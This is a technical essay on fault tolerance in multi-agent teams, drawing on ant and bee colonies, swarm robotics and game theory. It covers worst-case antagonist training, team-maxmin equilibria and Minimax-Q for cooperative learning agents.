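Most social insect colonies contain many workers that do very little, and the usual explanation is that they are a reserve. Charbonneau, Sasaki and Dornhaus (2017) tested this in *Who needs 'lazy' workers?*, using 20 colonies of the ant *Temnothorax rugatulus* averaging 65 workers each. They marked each ant with its own combination of paint colours, filmed the colonies on three days and recorded what every ant was doing second by second. On average, the ants spent 17 per cent of their time on tasks such as foraging and brood care, and 61 per cent standing still.

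The researchers then removed a fifth of the workers, taking the most active ants from five colonies, the most inactive from nine and a random selection from six. The active ants they removed had worked 42 per cent of the time, compared with a colony average of 18 per cent. If the remaining ants had not changed their behaviour, their average should have dropped to about 12 per cent. A week later, it did not differ significantly from the level before the removal, and many of the busiest ants had previously stood still or wandered around the nest.

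When the researchers removed inactive ants instead, no others became inactive to replace them, even after two weeks. The colony restores its lost work without refilling its reserve of inactive ants, so a second loss soon after the first would presumably be harder to make up.

With only five colonies, the researchers could have missed a modest drop in activity. Earlier tests in honeybees, bumblebees and wasps had found no such reserve. The experiment also covered the easiest kind of loss, because the researchers removed the ants from the nest, so nothing was left in the way of the others. The equivalent in the factory would be a crashed agent that somebody has already taken off the belt.

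### Decisions by quorum

Ants of the same genus live in fragile places such as hollow acorns and often have to move. *How ants use quorum sensing to estimate the average quality* describes how the rock ant chooses a new nest. A scout that finds a promising site leads nestmates there one at a time, which is very slow. According to *Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information Use in Ants*, each recruit inspects the site independently and may then start recruiting too. Once the number of ants inside reaches a threshold called the *quorum*, the recruiters switch to carrying nestmates and brood there, which is much faster. Ants recruit more quickly to good sites, so these tend to reach the quorum first.

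*How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* reports that ant colonies chose a nest just as quickly and accurately when experimenters prevented individual ants from comparing nests. It also describes a test in which honeybee swarms chose between two nest boxes. Researchers removed every bee that had found both boxes, about 18 per cent of the scouts, and the swarms still chose without delay. However, the two boxes were equally good, so comparing them would not have helped much.

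A quorum protects a colony against losing particular scouts and against the poor judgement of a few, because a single ant cannot trigger the move. It works much like Schneider's vote counting and has the same weakness. If every ant overlooks the same defect in a nest, the colony will move in. Removing scouts tests only what happens when they are missing, not what happens when they recruit for a bad site.

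### Bees that remove each other's eggs

Some honeybees work against the common interest of the colony. Workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Other workers remove these eggs, a behaviour biologists call *worker policing*.

In *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, Visscher (1996) measured how often workers lay male eggs in four colonies of 30,000 to 40,000 workers. He chose colonies in which an enzyme in the egg usually showed whether the queen or a worker had laid it, and tested nearly 2,000 male eggs. After correcting for worker eggs the enzyme test missed, he estimated that workers had laid 2.75 per cent of the eggs in two-hour collections, but only 0.29 per cent in 16-hour collections.

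To work out how many eggs the workers had laid originally, Visscher placed known worker eggs in the hives and counted how many were left every 15 minutes. They disappeared at a rate $r$ of 0.026 per minute, so half were gone after about 27 minutes. If workers lay evenly over a period $T$, the share of their eggs still present at the end is

$$P = \frac{1-e^{-rT}}{rT}$$

This gives 31 per cent for two hours and 4 per cent for sixteen. Dividing the measured shares by these figures suggests that workers had laid about 9 or 7 per cent of the male eggs, but only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son. The colony therefore never gets rid of its defectors, and it stays cooperative because other workers keep removing their eggs.

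Policing also destroys some of the queen's eggs. *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* (2014) reports that workers kill about 98 per cent of worker-laid eggs, but over two days they also removed 9.6 per cent of the queen's eggs from cells for males. With Visscher's estimate, these rates imply that out of 1,000 male eggs, the bees would remove about 69 of the 70 laid by workers and about 89 of the 930 laid by the queen, so most of the eggs removed would be sound. The colony can tolerate these losses because the queen refilled 85 per cent of the emptied cells within three days. A team of four robots that shut down sound members at the same rate, without replacing them, would soon have none left.

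The bees also need to tell which eggs are wrong, and an experiment with ants suggests that exposure to such eggs can weaken this ability. *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* reports that, in groups kept without a queen, only 4 per cent of worker-laid eggs at first survived for a day. After nine weeks, 76.7 per cent survived in groups that had been given worker-laid eggs, compared with 24 per cent in groups that had been given queen-laid eggs. A fault detector that keeps learning from its surroundings could likewise come to accept a fault that lasts long enough.

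### What natural selection preserves

Worker policing looks like a service to the colony, but Ratnieks and Visscher, in *Worker policing in the honeybee* (1989), explain it by the genes of the workers that do it. A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 0.25. Her relatedness to her sisters' sons depends on how many males the queen has mated with. If $k$ unrelated males each father an equal share of the workers, it is

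$$r = \frac{1}{8} + \frac{1}{4k}$$

If a queen mates with one male, a worker's relatedness to a sister's son is 0.375, so she passes on more of her genes through a sister's son than through a brother. With two males, she is equally related to both, and with ten, her relatedness to a sister's son is only 0.15. Honeybee queens mate with ten to twenty males, which makes it worthwhile for workers to stop each other from reproducing. In bumblebees and stingless bees, whose queens mate with one male, workers' sons are common.

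The same behaviour can therefore help or hinder the spread of a worker's genes depending on the queen's mating habits, even if the colony has the same work to do. Selection preserves whatever spreads genes, and a reliable food supply matters only as far as it helps them spread. A designer who wants three of four jobs finished within 50 steps cannot assume that a mechanism from nature serves this purpose.

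Natural selection can also continue when whole groups die out. The colonies that biologists study descend from ones that survived, and colonies whose members coped badly with losses left fewer descendants or none. Factory owners cannot test designs by letting most of their factories fail, but they can let simulated factories fail.

### When a broken robot is worse than a dead one

Swarm robotics, which uses many simple robots without a central controller, adopted the idea that large groups are naturally robust. Winfield and Nembrini noted in *Safety in Numbers* (2006) that researchers claimed this far more often than they tested it. Bjerknes and Winfield tested it in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2013) with ten e-pucks, small two-wheeled robots that had to move together towards an infrared beacon.

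Each robot turns away from others that come too close, and if it has not had to do this for 2.5 seconds, it turns towards the estimated centre of the group. Robots that can see the beacon stay slightly farther from other robots than those whose view is blocked, and this difference makes the whole group drift towards the beacon. A single robot cannot head for the beacon because its sensor detects only whether the beacon is visible, not where it is. The researchers found that the group needs at least five robots.

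Bjerknes and Winfield then made robots fail and measured how long the rest of the swarm took to get clear of them, which they called the *self-repair time*:

| Failure in a swarm of ten | Mean self-repair time |
|---|---|
| None (time to pass the same distance) | 328 s |
| One dead robot | 387 s |
| Two dead robots | 453 s |
| One robot with failed motors only | 879 s |
| Two robots with failed motors only | 1,279 s, in the six of ten runs where the swarm reached the beacon |

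A robot that fails completely is only an obstacle to the others, but one that loses only its motors does more harm because it still sends out its infrared signal. Its neighbours treat it as part of the group and keep turning back towards it, which holds the group back. In some runs, healthy robots stayed behind with it. Robots with failed sensors caused less trouble. They slowed the swarm down, but the whole group still reached its destination.

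This adds to the fault classes of distributed computing, where a crash is the mildest fault. In the swarm, a robot that has lost only one function does more harm, without any hostile intent, than one that has lost everything, because the others still respond to it. Teammates trained by reinforcement learning could make the same mistake if they respond to a stuck agent as if it were working.

### Whether a larger swarm lasts longer

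Bjerknes and Winfield modelled the swarm as a *k-out-of-N system*, which works as long as at least $k$ of its $N$ members do. If robots fail independently after an average of $M$ hours, the probability that the swarm still works after time $t$ is

$$R(t)=\sum_{i=k}^{N}\binom{N}{i}\left(e^{-t/M}\right)^{i}\left(1-e^{-t/M}\right)^{N-i}$$

The term $e^{-t/M}$ is the probability that a single robot still works. The researchers set $M$ to eight hours, a figure from an earlier study of 13 robots from other manufacturers. With ten robots and $k=5$, the formula gives 99.5 per cent after 100 minutes but only 29 per cent after eight hours. Doubling the swarm to twenty robots would raise the eight-hour figure to 91 per cent, so by this calculation a larger swarm is more resilient.

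But this assumes that failed robots do not hold the others back. A swarm of this kind with $N$ robots moves at a speed proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, and its diameter is proportional to $\sqrt{N}$. The swarm has to travel half its diameter on average to leave a failed robot behind, so the self-repair time is proportional to $N$. Bjerknes and Winfield estimated 87.9 seconds per robot from the 879 seconds measured with ten robots.

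A larger swarm also has more robots that can fail during self-repair. With 40 robots, self-repair takes 59 minutes, and an average of 4.6 robots fail in that time. The ten-robot trials suggested that a swarm can safely leave behind about a tenth of its members, or four out of 40. The probability that no more than a tenth fail is about 0.9 with 20 robots, about 0.5 with 40, and close to zero with 100.

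The results depend heavily on the assumption that a swarm can leave behind a tenth of its robots, which the researchers admit comes only from swarms of ten. If a swarm of 40 could leave behind a fifth, the same formula would give about 0.97. At 100 robots it would still give only about 0.09, so the larger fraction would only delay the decline. The model also assumes that every failure is of the worst kind, with dead motors and a working signal. If robots last 24 hours on average instead of eight, a swarm of 70 is as reliable as a swarm of 20 with the eight-hour robots.

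Extra members therefore help if the task needs a fixed number of working robots and the failed ones do not interfere. They can hurt if the number needed grows with the team, or if each failure delays all the others. Bjerknes and Winfield distinguish *team work*, which requires robots to interact, from *parallel work*, which each could do alone. The factory has features of both, since every agent carries its own job but shares the belts. Sixteen agents have more jobs to finish than four, and any of them can block the entry.

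### Finding the faulty robot

Millard (2016), in *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems*, also concludes that adding robots cannot solve the problem of partly failed ones, and that the swarm has to deal with them actively. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) repeats this conclusion and proposes a predictive approach to fault tolerance.

Some species of firefly flash in synchrony, and robots can use similar behaviour to detect failed teammates. In *From Fireflies to Fault Tolerant Swarms of Robots* (Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo, 2009), each robot flashes its lights and adjusts its rhythm to that of its neighbours. If a robot does not flash, the others treat it as failed. They can then grab it and drag it away, which the factory agents cannot do with a teammate stuck on a belt.

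The absence of flashing identifies a dead robot well, but a robot whose motors have failed may keep flashing unless it notices the fault and switches its lights off. Christensen's thesis, *Fault Detection in Autonomous Robots*, also covers detectors that learn to recognise several kinds of sensor and motor faults, including faults in another robot. Such a detector could in principle find a robot with failed motors that is still flashing.

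Bjerknes and Winfield suggested a different model, the immune system, which has to find harmful cells among many healthy ones. Researchers have since developed detectors in which each robot watches its neighbours for behaviour that deviates from the norm, so nobody has to list every possible fault beforehand. But the method needs enough neighbours that behave alike. In a team of four where each agent has its own role, every agent may look abnormal. If an update reaches most of the team first, the agents still running the old version will stand out.

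### Making false reports expensive

Detectors that look for unusual movement do not help against a robot that moves normally but sends false information. Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, gave their robots a kind of money to deal with this problem. The robots drive at random over a floor of black and white tiles and have to agree on the share of white ones, which is 25 per cent. The rules are stored on a *blockchain*, a shared record of which every robot keeps a copy and which no single robot can change:

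1. Every robot receives a basic income of 20 tokens at intervals that keep doubling.
2. Sending an estimate costs 40 tokens.
3. The first full round of estimates is averaged. In later rounds, the program discards every estimate that differs from the current average by more than 20 percentage points.
4. Robots whose estimates pass get their 40 tokens back and share the tokens of those whose estimates did not.

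If 13 of 16 estimates pass, for example, each of the 13 robots gains about 9.2 tokens. Robots that keep sending false values run out of tokens and can no longer take part.

The researchers tested this with up to 24 real robots. When nine of the 24 always reported that there were no white tiles, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points. Simply averaging all reports would give an error of about nine points. In simulated swarms of up to 120 robots, a quarter of them faulty, the median error stayed below three points. Swarms of 120 robots took less than twice as long to agree as swarms of eight.

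The false reports in these tests were fairly crude because the faulty robots sent either zero or random values. A robot that always reported 10 per cent would be only 15 points off the true value, so it would stay within the limit and earn tokens while pulling the average down. Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that smarter robots could get around their rules, and that the method fails if more than half of the swarm is faulty. The method also requires a fixed list of members, because otherwise one intruder could pose as many robots. In one run, two honest robots earned much less than the others because their first estimates happened to be inaccurate.

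Like voting, the token economy limits only a robot's influence on the shared estimate and does nothing about one that blocks a belt.

### What a small learned team can copy

The easiest lesson to apply comes from the anchored swarm. In those experiments, a robot with failed motors delayed the others far more than a completely failed robot did. If it had stopped signalling when its motors failed, the others could have treated it as an obstacle and moved on. A learned team can do something similar, even with four members, if a faulty agent reports itself out of service and the others are trained to go around it. The agent must be able to recognise the fault, and the others need a free route.

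A reserve requires members that can take over from each other. The factory's rules do not let one agent pass its tasks to another, even when their robots have identical hardware and the same network. In social insects, between 50 and 70 per cent of the workers are inactive at any time, but few factory owners would buy twice as many robots as they need, because spare robots take up space and cost money while they wait. Charbonneau and colleagues expect the best size of a reserve to depend on how unpredictable the environment is.

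Quorums and token economies work for questions that several members can answer from their own observations. A team of four agents can use a simple quorum, closing a belt only after two of them report it blocked. This protects against one false report but fails if only one agent can see the belt, which will often happen when each agent sees only a 5 × 5 area. An ant colony, by contrast, can send many scouts to the same nest.

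Policing depends most on having many members, because it removes some healthy members by mistake and the group must be able to easily replace them. Detectors that learn normal behavior from the majority also need many similar members. A small team of learning agents will therefore need a more precise way to identify the faulty agent, or policies that still work when it cannot.

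## Why a cooperative task may be treated as a zero-sum game

A small team often cannot tell which of its members has changed, so its policies have to work whichever one it is. Phan proposes preparing the team for the most harmful behaviour possible. The designer therefore trains some agents to minimise the reward, even though every agent in the factory earns the same reward.

### From a shared reward to opposed rewards

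Cooperative training searches for the joint policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return $J(\pi)$. The team earns that return only if every agent follows its part of $\pi$.

Since no list of possible changes could be complete, Phan follows the engineers of distributed systems, who plan for the worst case without going through every fault. Suppose that up to $f$ members may change, that nobody knows which ones, and that a changed member may take any action it is capable of. The team can then count only on the lowest return that any such group could cause, and the best policy is the one that makes this lowest return as high as possible:

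$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\substack{K \subseteq D \\ |K| \le f}}\;\min_{\pi'_K}\; J(\pi_{-K},\, \pi'_K)$$

Here $D$ is the set of all agents, $K$ is the group that has changed, $\pi'_K$ is the policy its members now follow, and $\pi_{-K}$ stands for the policies of the other agents. The value of the expression is called the *worst-case value*.

Choosing $\pi'_K$ to minimize $J$ is the same as choosing it to maximize $-J$, so the changed agents can be modeled as players who receive $-r_t$ whenever the others receive $r_t$. One side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, which makes this a *zero-sum game*. Phan and colleagues (2020) call the changed agents antagonists and the others protagonists. The members of each side share a reward, so each side is itself a cooperative team. A real faulty agent need not have this goal, because the antagonists are only a way to compute the minimum of $J$.

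The designer fixes $\pi$ first, so the antagonists act with full knowledge of how their former teammates behave, and they may coordinate. Since a changed agent may also behave exactly as before, a larger group can always do at least as much harm as any smaller group it contains. The designer therefore needs to check only groups of exactly $f$ members, but with sixteen agents and $f = 4$ there are still 1,820 of them.

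Finding the worst behaviour of one group is a familiar problem. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) explains that the sound agents' policies are fixed during this search and can be treated as part of the environment. The search is therefore an ordinary single-agent learning problem if the group has one antagonist, and a cooperative one if it has several. Finding the outer maximum is much harder, because every adjustment to $\pi$ changes all 1,820 of these problems. Phan and colleagues call it intractable to prepare each agent for all of them.

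### A game for two agents

A small example with invented numbers shows how much the two goals can differ. Two agents each choose between working together on a large job (T), working individually on small ones (I) and blocking the belt (B). The table gives the reward that both receive for each combination of actions by agent 1 (rows) and agent 2 (columns). Agent 1 never has a reason to block, because working individually always gives a higher reward.

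| Agent 1 | Agent 2 plays T | Agent 2 plays I | Agent 2 plays B | Lowest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| I | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| T with probability 1/11, otherwise I | 4.55 | 5.82 | 4.55 | 4.55 |

Cooperative training should lead both agents to choose T, for a reward of 10. But if agent 2 changes, agent 1 may get nothing by choosing T, whereas choosing I guarantees a reward of 4 whatever agent 2 does.

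Agent 1 can secure slightly more by choosing at random. If it plays T with probability $q$, it expects $4+6q$ against T, $6-2q$ against I and $5-5q$ against B. Raising $q$ helps against T and hurts against B, so the lowest of the three is highest where those two are equal:

$$4+6q = 5-5q \quad\Rightarrow\quad q=\tfrac{1}{11}, \qquad \text{worst-case value} = \tfrac{50}{11} \approx 4.55$$

This works only if agent 2 has to choose before it sees agent 1's action. A hostile agent 2 that knows agent 1 will play T will block, and if it knows agent 1 will play I, it will play T, so agent 1 can again guarantee at most 4. Factory agents can see where their teammates are, so a hostile one could at least react a step later.

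The most harmful teammate plays B with probability 6/11 and T with probability 5/11, which limits agent 1 to an average of 50/11 whichever of its two useful actions it takes. If the teammate always blocked, agent 1 could work individually and earn 5. Because the teammate plays T nearly half of the time, as a good one would, the others will have difficulty recognising it from a few actions.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Every optimal joint policy of a cooperative game is a Nash equilibrium, but an equilibrium need not be optimal, although Phan equates the two. In this game, both agents playing T is an equilibrium and the optimum. Both playing I, for a reward of 6, is also an equilibrium, because an agent that switches alone lowers the reward to 4 or 5. Agents that each improve their own policy can therefore settle on both playing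 I even if nobody planned for faults.

### Several sound agents against one opponent

When more than one sound agent remains, the protagonists have to resist the antagonist without being able to act as a single player. *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) introduced the standard concept for this situation. It considers games in which all members of a team receive the same payoff and an adversary receives the negative of that payoff. The members may agree on their strategies beforehand, but each randomizes independently during play. A *team-maxmin equilibrium* is the agreement that guarantees the team the highest payoff possible under these conditions.

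Two teammates each choose 0 or 1 while an adversary guesses. The team wins 1 if both teammates choose the same number and the adversary guesses the other one. If the teammates independently choose 1 with probabilities $a$ and $b$, the team wins with probability $ab$ when the adversary guesses 0 and $(1-a)(1-b)$ when it guesses 1. The product of these two probabilities is $a(1-a)\,b(1-b)$, which is at most 1/16, so the smaller is at most 1/4. The teammates reach this limit if each tosses a separate fair coin.

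If the teammates could both see a coin hidden from the adversary, they would always choose the same number and the adversary would guess it half the time, so the team would secure 1/2. Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016), in *Team–maxmin equilibrium*, call the ratio of the team's value with a shared coin to its value without one the *price of uncorrelation*. They prove that for $n$ players, counting the adversary, with $m$ actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, this ratio is at most $m^{n-2}$, and that some games reach this bound. The coin game has three players and two actions, so its ratio of 2 is the worst possible. Without a shared coin, three sound factory agents with six actions each could lose up to a factor of 36 against one antagonist in a single step, though in some games the lack of a coin doesn't lower the team's value.

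Agents trained for decentralised execution normally randomise separately. Phan defines the team's joint policy as the product of the individual policies, so the agents' random choices are independent apart from what several agents observe in common. Engineers could provide a shared coin by giving all the agents the same list of random numbers before deployment. However, the opponent here is a former teammate, so an intruder who takes over a robot also gets its copy of the list and can guess correctly every time. A team that relied on the list would win nothing in the coin game, compared with 1/4 for independent coins.

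Because the teammates flip separate coins, the result also depends on which side commits to its strategy first. In a zero-sum game between two individual players, the order makes no difference when both play optimally. In the coin game, if the adversary commits first, its best strategy is to guess at random, and the teammates then win half the time by both choosing 0. If the team commits first, it can guarantee winning only 1/4 of the time. A designer who tests protagonists only against antagonists trained earlier may therefore overestimate the performance that the protagonists can guarantee.

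### How hard it is to find the equilibrium

The coin game also has a bad Nash equilibrium. If both teammates always choose 0 and the adversary always guesses 0, the team wins nothing. Neither teammate can do better by switching to 1 alone, because the team also wins nothing when their numbers differ. Basilico and colleagues use games with three players and two actions each to prove that the worst Nash equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the team-maxmin equilibrium. The team-maxmin equilibrium is always the best Nash equilibrium for the team, so an algorithm that stops at the first equilibrium it finds may miss most of the available reward.

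Finding the best one is hard. Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals (2026), in *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games*, summarise what theorists have established for games with a single round:

| What is to be computed | Opponent | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The team-maxmin equilibrium | One adversary | FNP-hard, even approximately |
| Any exact Nash equilibrium | One adversary | CLS-complete, even for two teammates |
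| Any approximate Nash equilibrium | One adversary | Polynomial time |
| A Nash equilibrium | A second team | Intractable in general |

Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for FNP-hard or CLS-complete problems, and most theorists doubt that one exists. One method that Basilico and colleagues describe tries combinations of simple strategies. For two teammates with ten actions each, it needs more than $2^{87}$ trials to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the teammates could base their choices on a shared coin, the team would count as a single player and linear programming could find its best strategy, but the number of joint actions in that program grows exponentially with the number of teammates.

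The case in the last row is the one that a team with several changed members faces, because antagonists who share a reward form a second team. Maddila and colleagues show that the problem becomes easier if the adversaries are independent, like several poachers in one reserve who do not work together. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Each adversary picks its best response to the team's current strategies.
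2. Each team member shifts its own strategy slightly in the direction that improves the team's result.
3. A linear program computes matching strategies for the adversaries.
4. The algorithm stops if no player could gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by changing its own strategy.

The proven limit on the number of repetitions is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^4$, so a tenfold gain in precision may take 10,000 times as many repetitions. Each adversary's payoff must depend only on its own action and the team's. Two faulty robots that block both ways round a machine do not meet this condition, because the harm each does depends on where the other stands.

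A factory episode lasts many steps, so it is a *Markov game*, in which the players' actions also determine the situation they face next. *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis et al., 2022) presents the first polynomial-time algorithm for finding an approximate Nash equilibrium in Markov games between a team and a single adversary. In this algorithm, too, each team member improves its own policy in small steps while the adversary plays a best response. The result applies to games in which everyone sees the full state, but factory agents see only part of it. The algorithm also does not guarantee a good equilibrium. Maddila and colleagues leave Markov games with several independent adversaries to future work.

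*On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) shows that, under certain conditions on the strategies and payoffs, a team-maxmin equilibrium exists in games with infinitely many strategies, such as those where actions vary continuously, like a robot's speed. This result does not help to compute the equilibrium. Designers of learning teams instead train antagonists alongside the protagonists, without a guarantee that either side reaches an equilibrium.

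### Fault tolerance as game theorists define it

The economist Eliaz (2002), in *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, applied fault tolerance, an idea from distributed computing, to people taking part in an auction or a vote. He imagines players in separate rooms who are each sent an e-mail with the rules and a suggested action. Up to $k$ players may be faulty because they did not receive the message, read it properly or understand it. Nobody knows which players are faulty or what they will do instead.

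The suggested actions $a^*$ form a *k-fault-tolerant Nash equilibrium* if each player does best by following the suggestion whatever the faulty players do, as long as the other sound players follow theirs. Written with payoffs $u_i$, the condition is

$$u_i(a_i^*,\, a_{\text{sound}}^*,\, a_M) \;\ge\; u_i(a_i,\, a_{\text{sound}}^*,\, a_M)$$

for every player $i$, every alternative action $a_i$, every group $M$ of at most $k$ other players and every combination of actions $a_M$ they might take. With $k=0$ this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. With $k=n-1$, each player's action has to be the best reply to everything the others could do.

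This is a much stricter condition than a high worst-case value. In the game with T, I and B, no pair of actions meets it for $k=1$. T is the best reply to T, and I is the best reply to I and B, so whichever action agent 1 chooses, another would sometimes have done better. The max-min policy is not meant to be the best reply in every case, only to limit how bad the outcome can be.

Eliaz gets round the difficulty by letting a planner write the rules of the game. He proves that, for a broad class of goals, the planner can obtain the desired outcome if there are at least three players and $k < \tfrac{1}{2}n - 1$. Under this condition, a sound player cannot create a majority by siding with all the faulty ones. The result therefore allows up to six faulty players among sixteen, one fewer than when sound computers vote on an output, and none among four. The limit is lower because Eliaz's sound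 players follow their own interests, while a computer runs its program. Learning agents resemble his players during training, since they keep only the behaviour that earns reward.

Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern dealt with faults and self-interest together in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (2006). Their *(k,t)-robust equilibrium* combines two requirements:

- *Resilience* to $k$ players, in the authors' own sense of the word, means that no group of up to $k$ players can gain by deviating together.
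- *Immunity* to $t$ players means that up to $t$ players who behave arbitrarily cannot reduce what the others receive.

In a $(k,t)$-robust equilibrium, no group of $k$ players can gain by changing their strategies together, even if $t$ other players behave arbitrarily. An ordinary Nash equilibrium is the case $k=1$, $t=0$.

The same line of research also covers when players can do without a *mediator*, a trusted party that collects everyone's information and tells each player what to do. The factory's dispatcher is a mediator. According to *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, a set of lecture slides, $n$ players can replace the mediator by exchanging messages if $n > 3k+3t$, even if they do not know each other's interests. If they know those interests and can punish anyone they catch deviating, $n > 2k+3t$ is enough. If they can broadcast messages to everyone, $n > 2k+2t$ is enough to replace the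 mediator approximately. With sixteen members and $k=1$, these conditions allow up to four, four and six faulty members, respectively.

A common reward removes the reason to form a selfish coalition, since nobody can gain without everyone gaining. With $k=0$, the first condition becomes $n>3t$, the limit that Lamport and colleagues found for agreement without signatures. The factory team cannot achieve immunity, however, because an agent that stops at the start leaves four tasks unfinished and never reaches the exit. Everyone then loses at least those five points, whatever the other agents do. The team can still have a worst-case value, which is a weaker guarantee that does not require avoiding all losses.

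### What worst-case play costs

Phan opens his chapter on resilience with a question from Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* about whether people assume they are playing a zero-sum game when they are not. Critics can ask the same about his method, because a dead motor, a misread camera image and an update that changes an agent's behavior are all faults without hostile intent. A policy built for the worst case gives up reward in every normal episode to guard against an opponent that may never appear.

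The game for two agents shows how much. Suppose agent 2 changes with probability $p$ and otherwise matches whatever agent 1 has settled on. A hostile agent 2 blocks if agent 1 plays T, and plays T if agent 1 plays I. The expected rewards are then

$$\text{T: } 10(1-p) + 0\cdot p = 10-10p \qquad\qquad \text{I: } 6(1-p) + 4p = 6-2p$$

T is the better choice when $p < 0.5$. If agent 2 turns hostile in one episode out of twenty, T gives an average reward of 9.5 and I gives 5.9. Choosing I would then reduce agent 1's average reward by more than a third to protect it against something that rarely happens.

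For other kinds of faults, the threshold lies elsewhere:

| What the changed agent 2 does | Expected reward of T | Expected reward of I | T is better until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever harms agent 1 most | $10-10p$ | $6-2p$ | $p=0.50$ |
| Always blocks, as a dead robot on the belt would | $10-10p$ | $6-p$ | $p=0.44$ |
| Always works individually, as a new version might | $10-6p$ | $6$ | $p=0.67$ |
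| Picks one of the three actions at random | $10-5.33p$ | $6-p$ | $p=0.92$ |

Preparing for the worst case is rarely worthwhile when faults are random, so *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent RL* (2021) measures resilience by how well a group recovers from random disturbances of limited size. Its experiments suggest that agents become more resilient in a changing environment when they learn to collaborate and communicate. Designers may therefore get some protection from improving cooperation alone, as Li and colleagues also found for mild disturbances.

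Worst-case play also makes it harder to work with a good newcomer, because a pure max-min policy gives agent 1 no reason to cooperate. If an updated agent 2 still chooses the large job and agent 1 always plays I, the reward is 4 instead of a possible 10.

The max-min objective can't distinguish good policies from poor ones when the worst case is equally bad for all of them. If blocking reduced the reward of I to 0 as well, T, I and every mixture of them would have a worst-case value of 0 and be rated equal, even though T earns 10 with a sound teammate. Similarly, if a hostile agent in the factory can always reach the entry belt before the others have passed it, none of their policies can achieve anything, and they learn nothing from training for that case.

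The danger grows with the number of antagonists. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* criticises methods in which each agent treats all its teammates as adversaries, because the resulting policies are overly pessimistic. Phan and colleagues (2021) write that an agent trained this way may learn poor policies if it cannot solve the task alone, because it then receives too little reward to learn from. This is a reason to keep $f$ small, but not to reject the zero-sum model itself.

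### What the worst-case value covers

Supporters of worst-case modelling can answer that the table of thresholds is useful only to a designer who already knows what kind of fault to expect. Suppose agent 2 changes in 60 per cent of episodes. Agent 1 should play I if agent 2 dies on the belt, because I earns 5.4 and T earns 4, but it should play T if agent 2 acts at random, because T then earns 6.8 and I earns 5.4.

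The max-min policy earns at least 4.55 on average against every possible teammate, including one with a defect that no engineer anticipated, so nobody needs to list the faults or estimate how likely they are. Eliaz defends his own definition in the same way and recommends it where identifying every reasonable mistake would take a lot of work. Past frequencies are also a poor guide to two of Phan's three causes of change. An update can raise the probability of a change from almost zero to one on the day the operator installs it, and an intruder can study the team and pick the most harmful behaviour.

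When agent 1 plays T, the dead robot in the table does exactly as much damage as a hostile agent. When agent 1 works individually (I), a hostile teammate would switch to T, but the dead robot cannot, so agent 1 earns more from I with the dead robot than with a hostile teammate. The threshold at which agent 1 should stop playing T is therefore even lower with the dead robot.

The guarantee fails if more than $f$ members change, which is a real possibility when they all run the same network. It also does not cover harm that the simulator leaves out, such as a robot knocking over a machine. Nobody can compute the exact minimum for a large team, so designers estimate it with trained antagonists. These may miss the most harmful behaviour, so the true worst-case value may be lower than the tests suggest.

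Designers do not have to choose one extreme. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* sets the objective

$$\max_{\pi}\;\Big[\,V_{\pi} + \mathbb{E}_{K}\big[\min_{\pi'_K} V(\pi_{-K}, \pi'_K)\big]\Big]$$

where $V_\pi$ is the expected return if nobody has changed, and the second term averages the worst-case returns over all possible groups $K$ of changed agents. For sixteen agents there are 65,535 such groups. In the two-agent game, counting only the case in which agent 2 has turned hostile, T scores $10+0$ and I scores $6+4$. The tie is no accident, since giving both terms the same weight is equivalent to assuming $p=0.5$. Later methods go further and limit how often an antagonist acts or let agents form beliefs about who has changed.

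A designer can also fix the lowest acceptable reward first and then maximise the normal one. Suppose a sound agent 2 always plays T, and agent 1 plays T with probability $q$, where $q$ is at least 1/11. Agent 1 then earns $4+6q$ normally and $5-5q$ in the worst case. If $g$ is the worst-case reward that the factory's owner insists on, the best normal reward is

$$10 - 1.2\,g$$

Each additional point of guaranteed reward lowers the normal reward by 1.2 points. An owner who insists on at least 2 points can expect 7.6 in a normal episode, while one who wants the full guarantee of 4.55 can expect no more than 4.55. Real teams have no table that gives this rate, so designers have to estimate it by training with different numbers of antagonists and comparing the results.

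## Training with antagonists placed at random in the team

To compare different numbers of antagonists, a designer needs antagonists that are good at harming the team. Nobody could write their policies by hand for a large team, so the antagonists have to learn too. Training methods differ mainly in how many teammates each agent learns to treat as possible antagonists.

### Two players with opposite goals

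Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), adapted Q-learning to games between two players with opposite goals. His *Minimax-Q* keeps an estimate $Q(s,a,o)$ for every combination of a state $s$, the learner's action $a$ and the opponent's action $o$. Ordinary Q-learning values the next state by the best action the learner could take there. Minimax-Q values it by what the learner can secure against the most harmful reply:

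$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{o}\,\sum_{a}\pi(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a,o)$$

$$Q(s,a,o) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a,o) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

The learner maximises over action probabilities rather than single actions, solving a small linear program at every step. The same kind of calculation gave agent 1 a 1/11 chance of playing T in the two-agent game.

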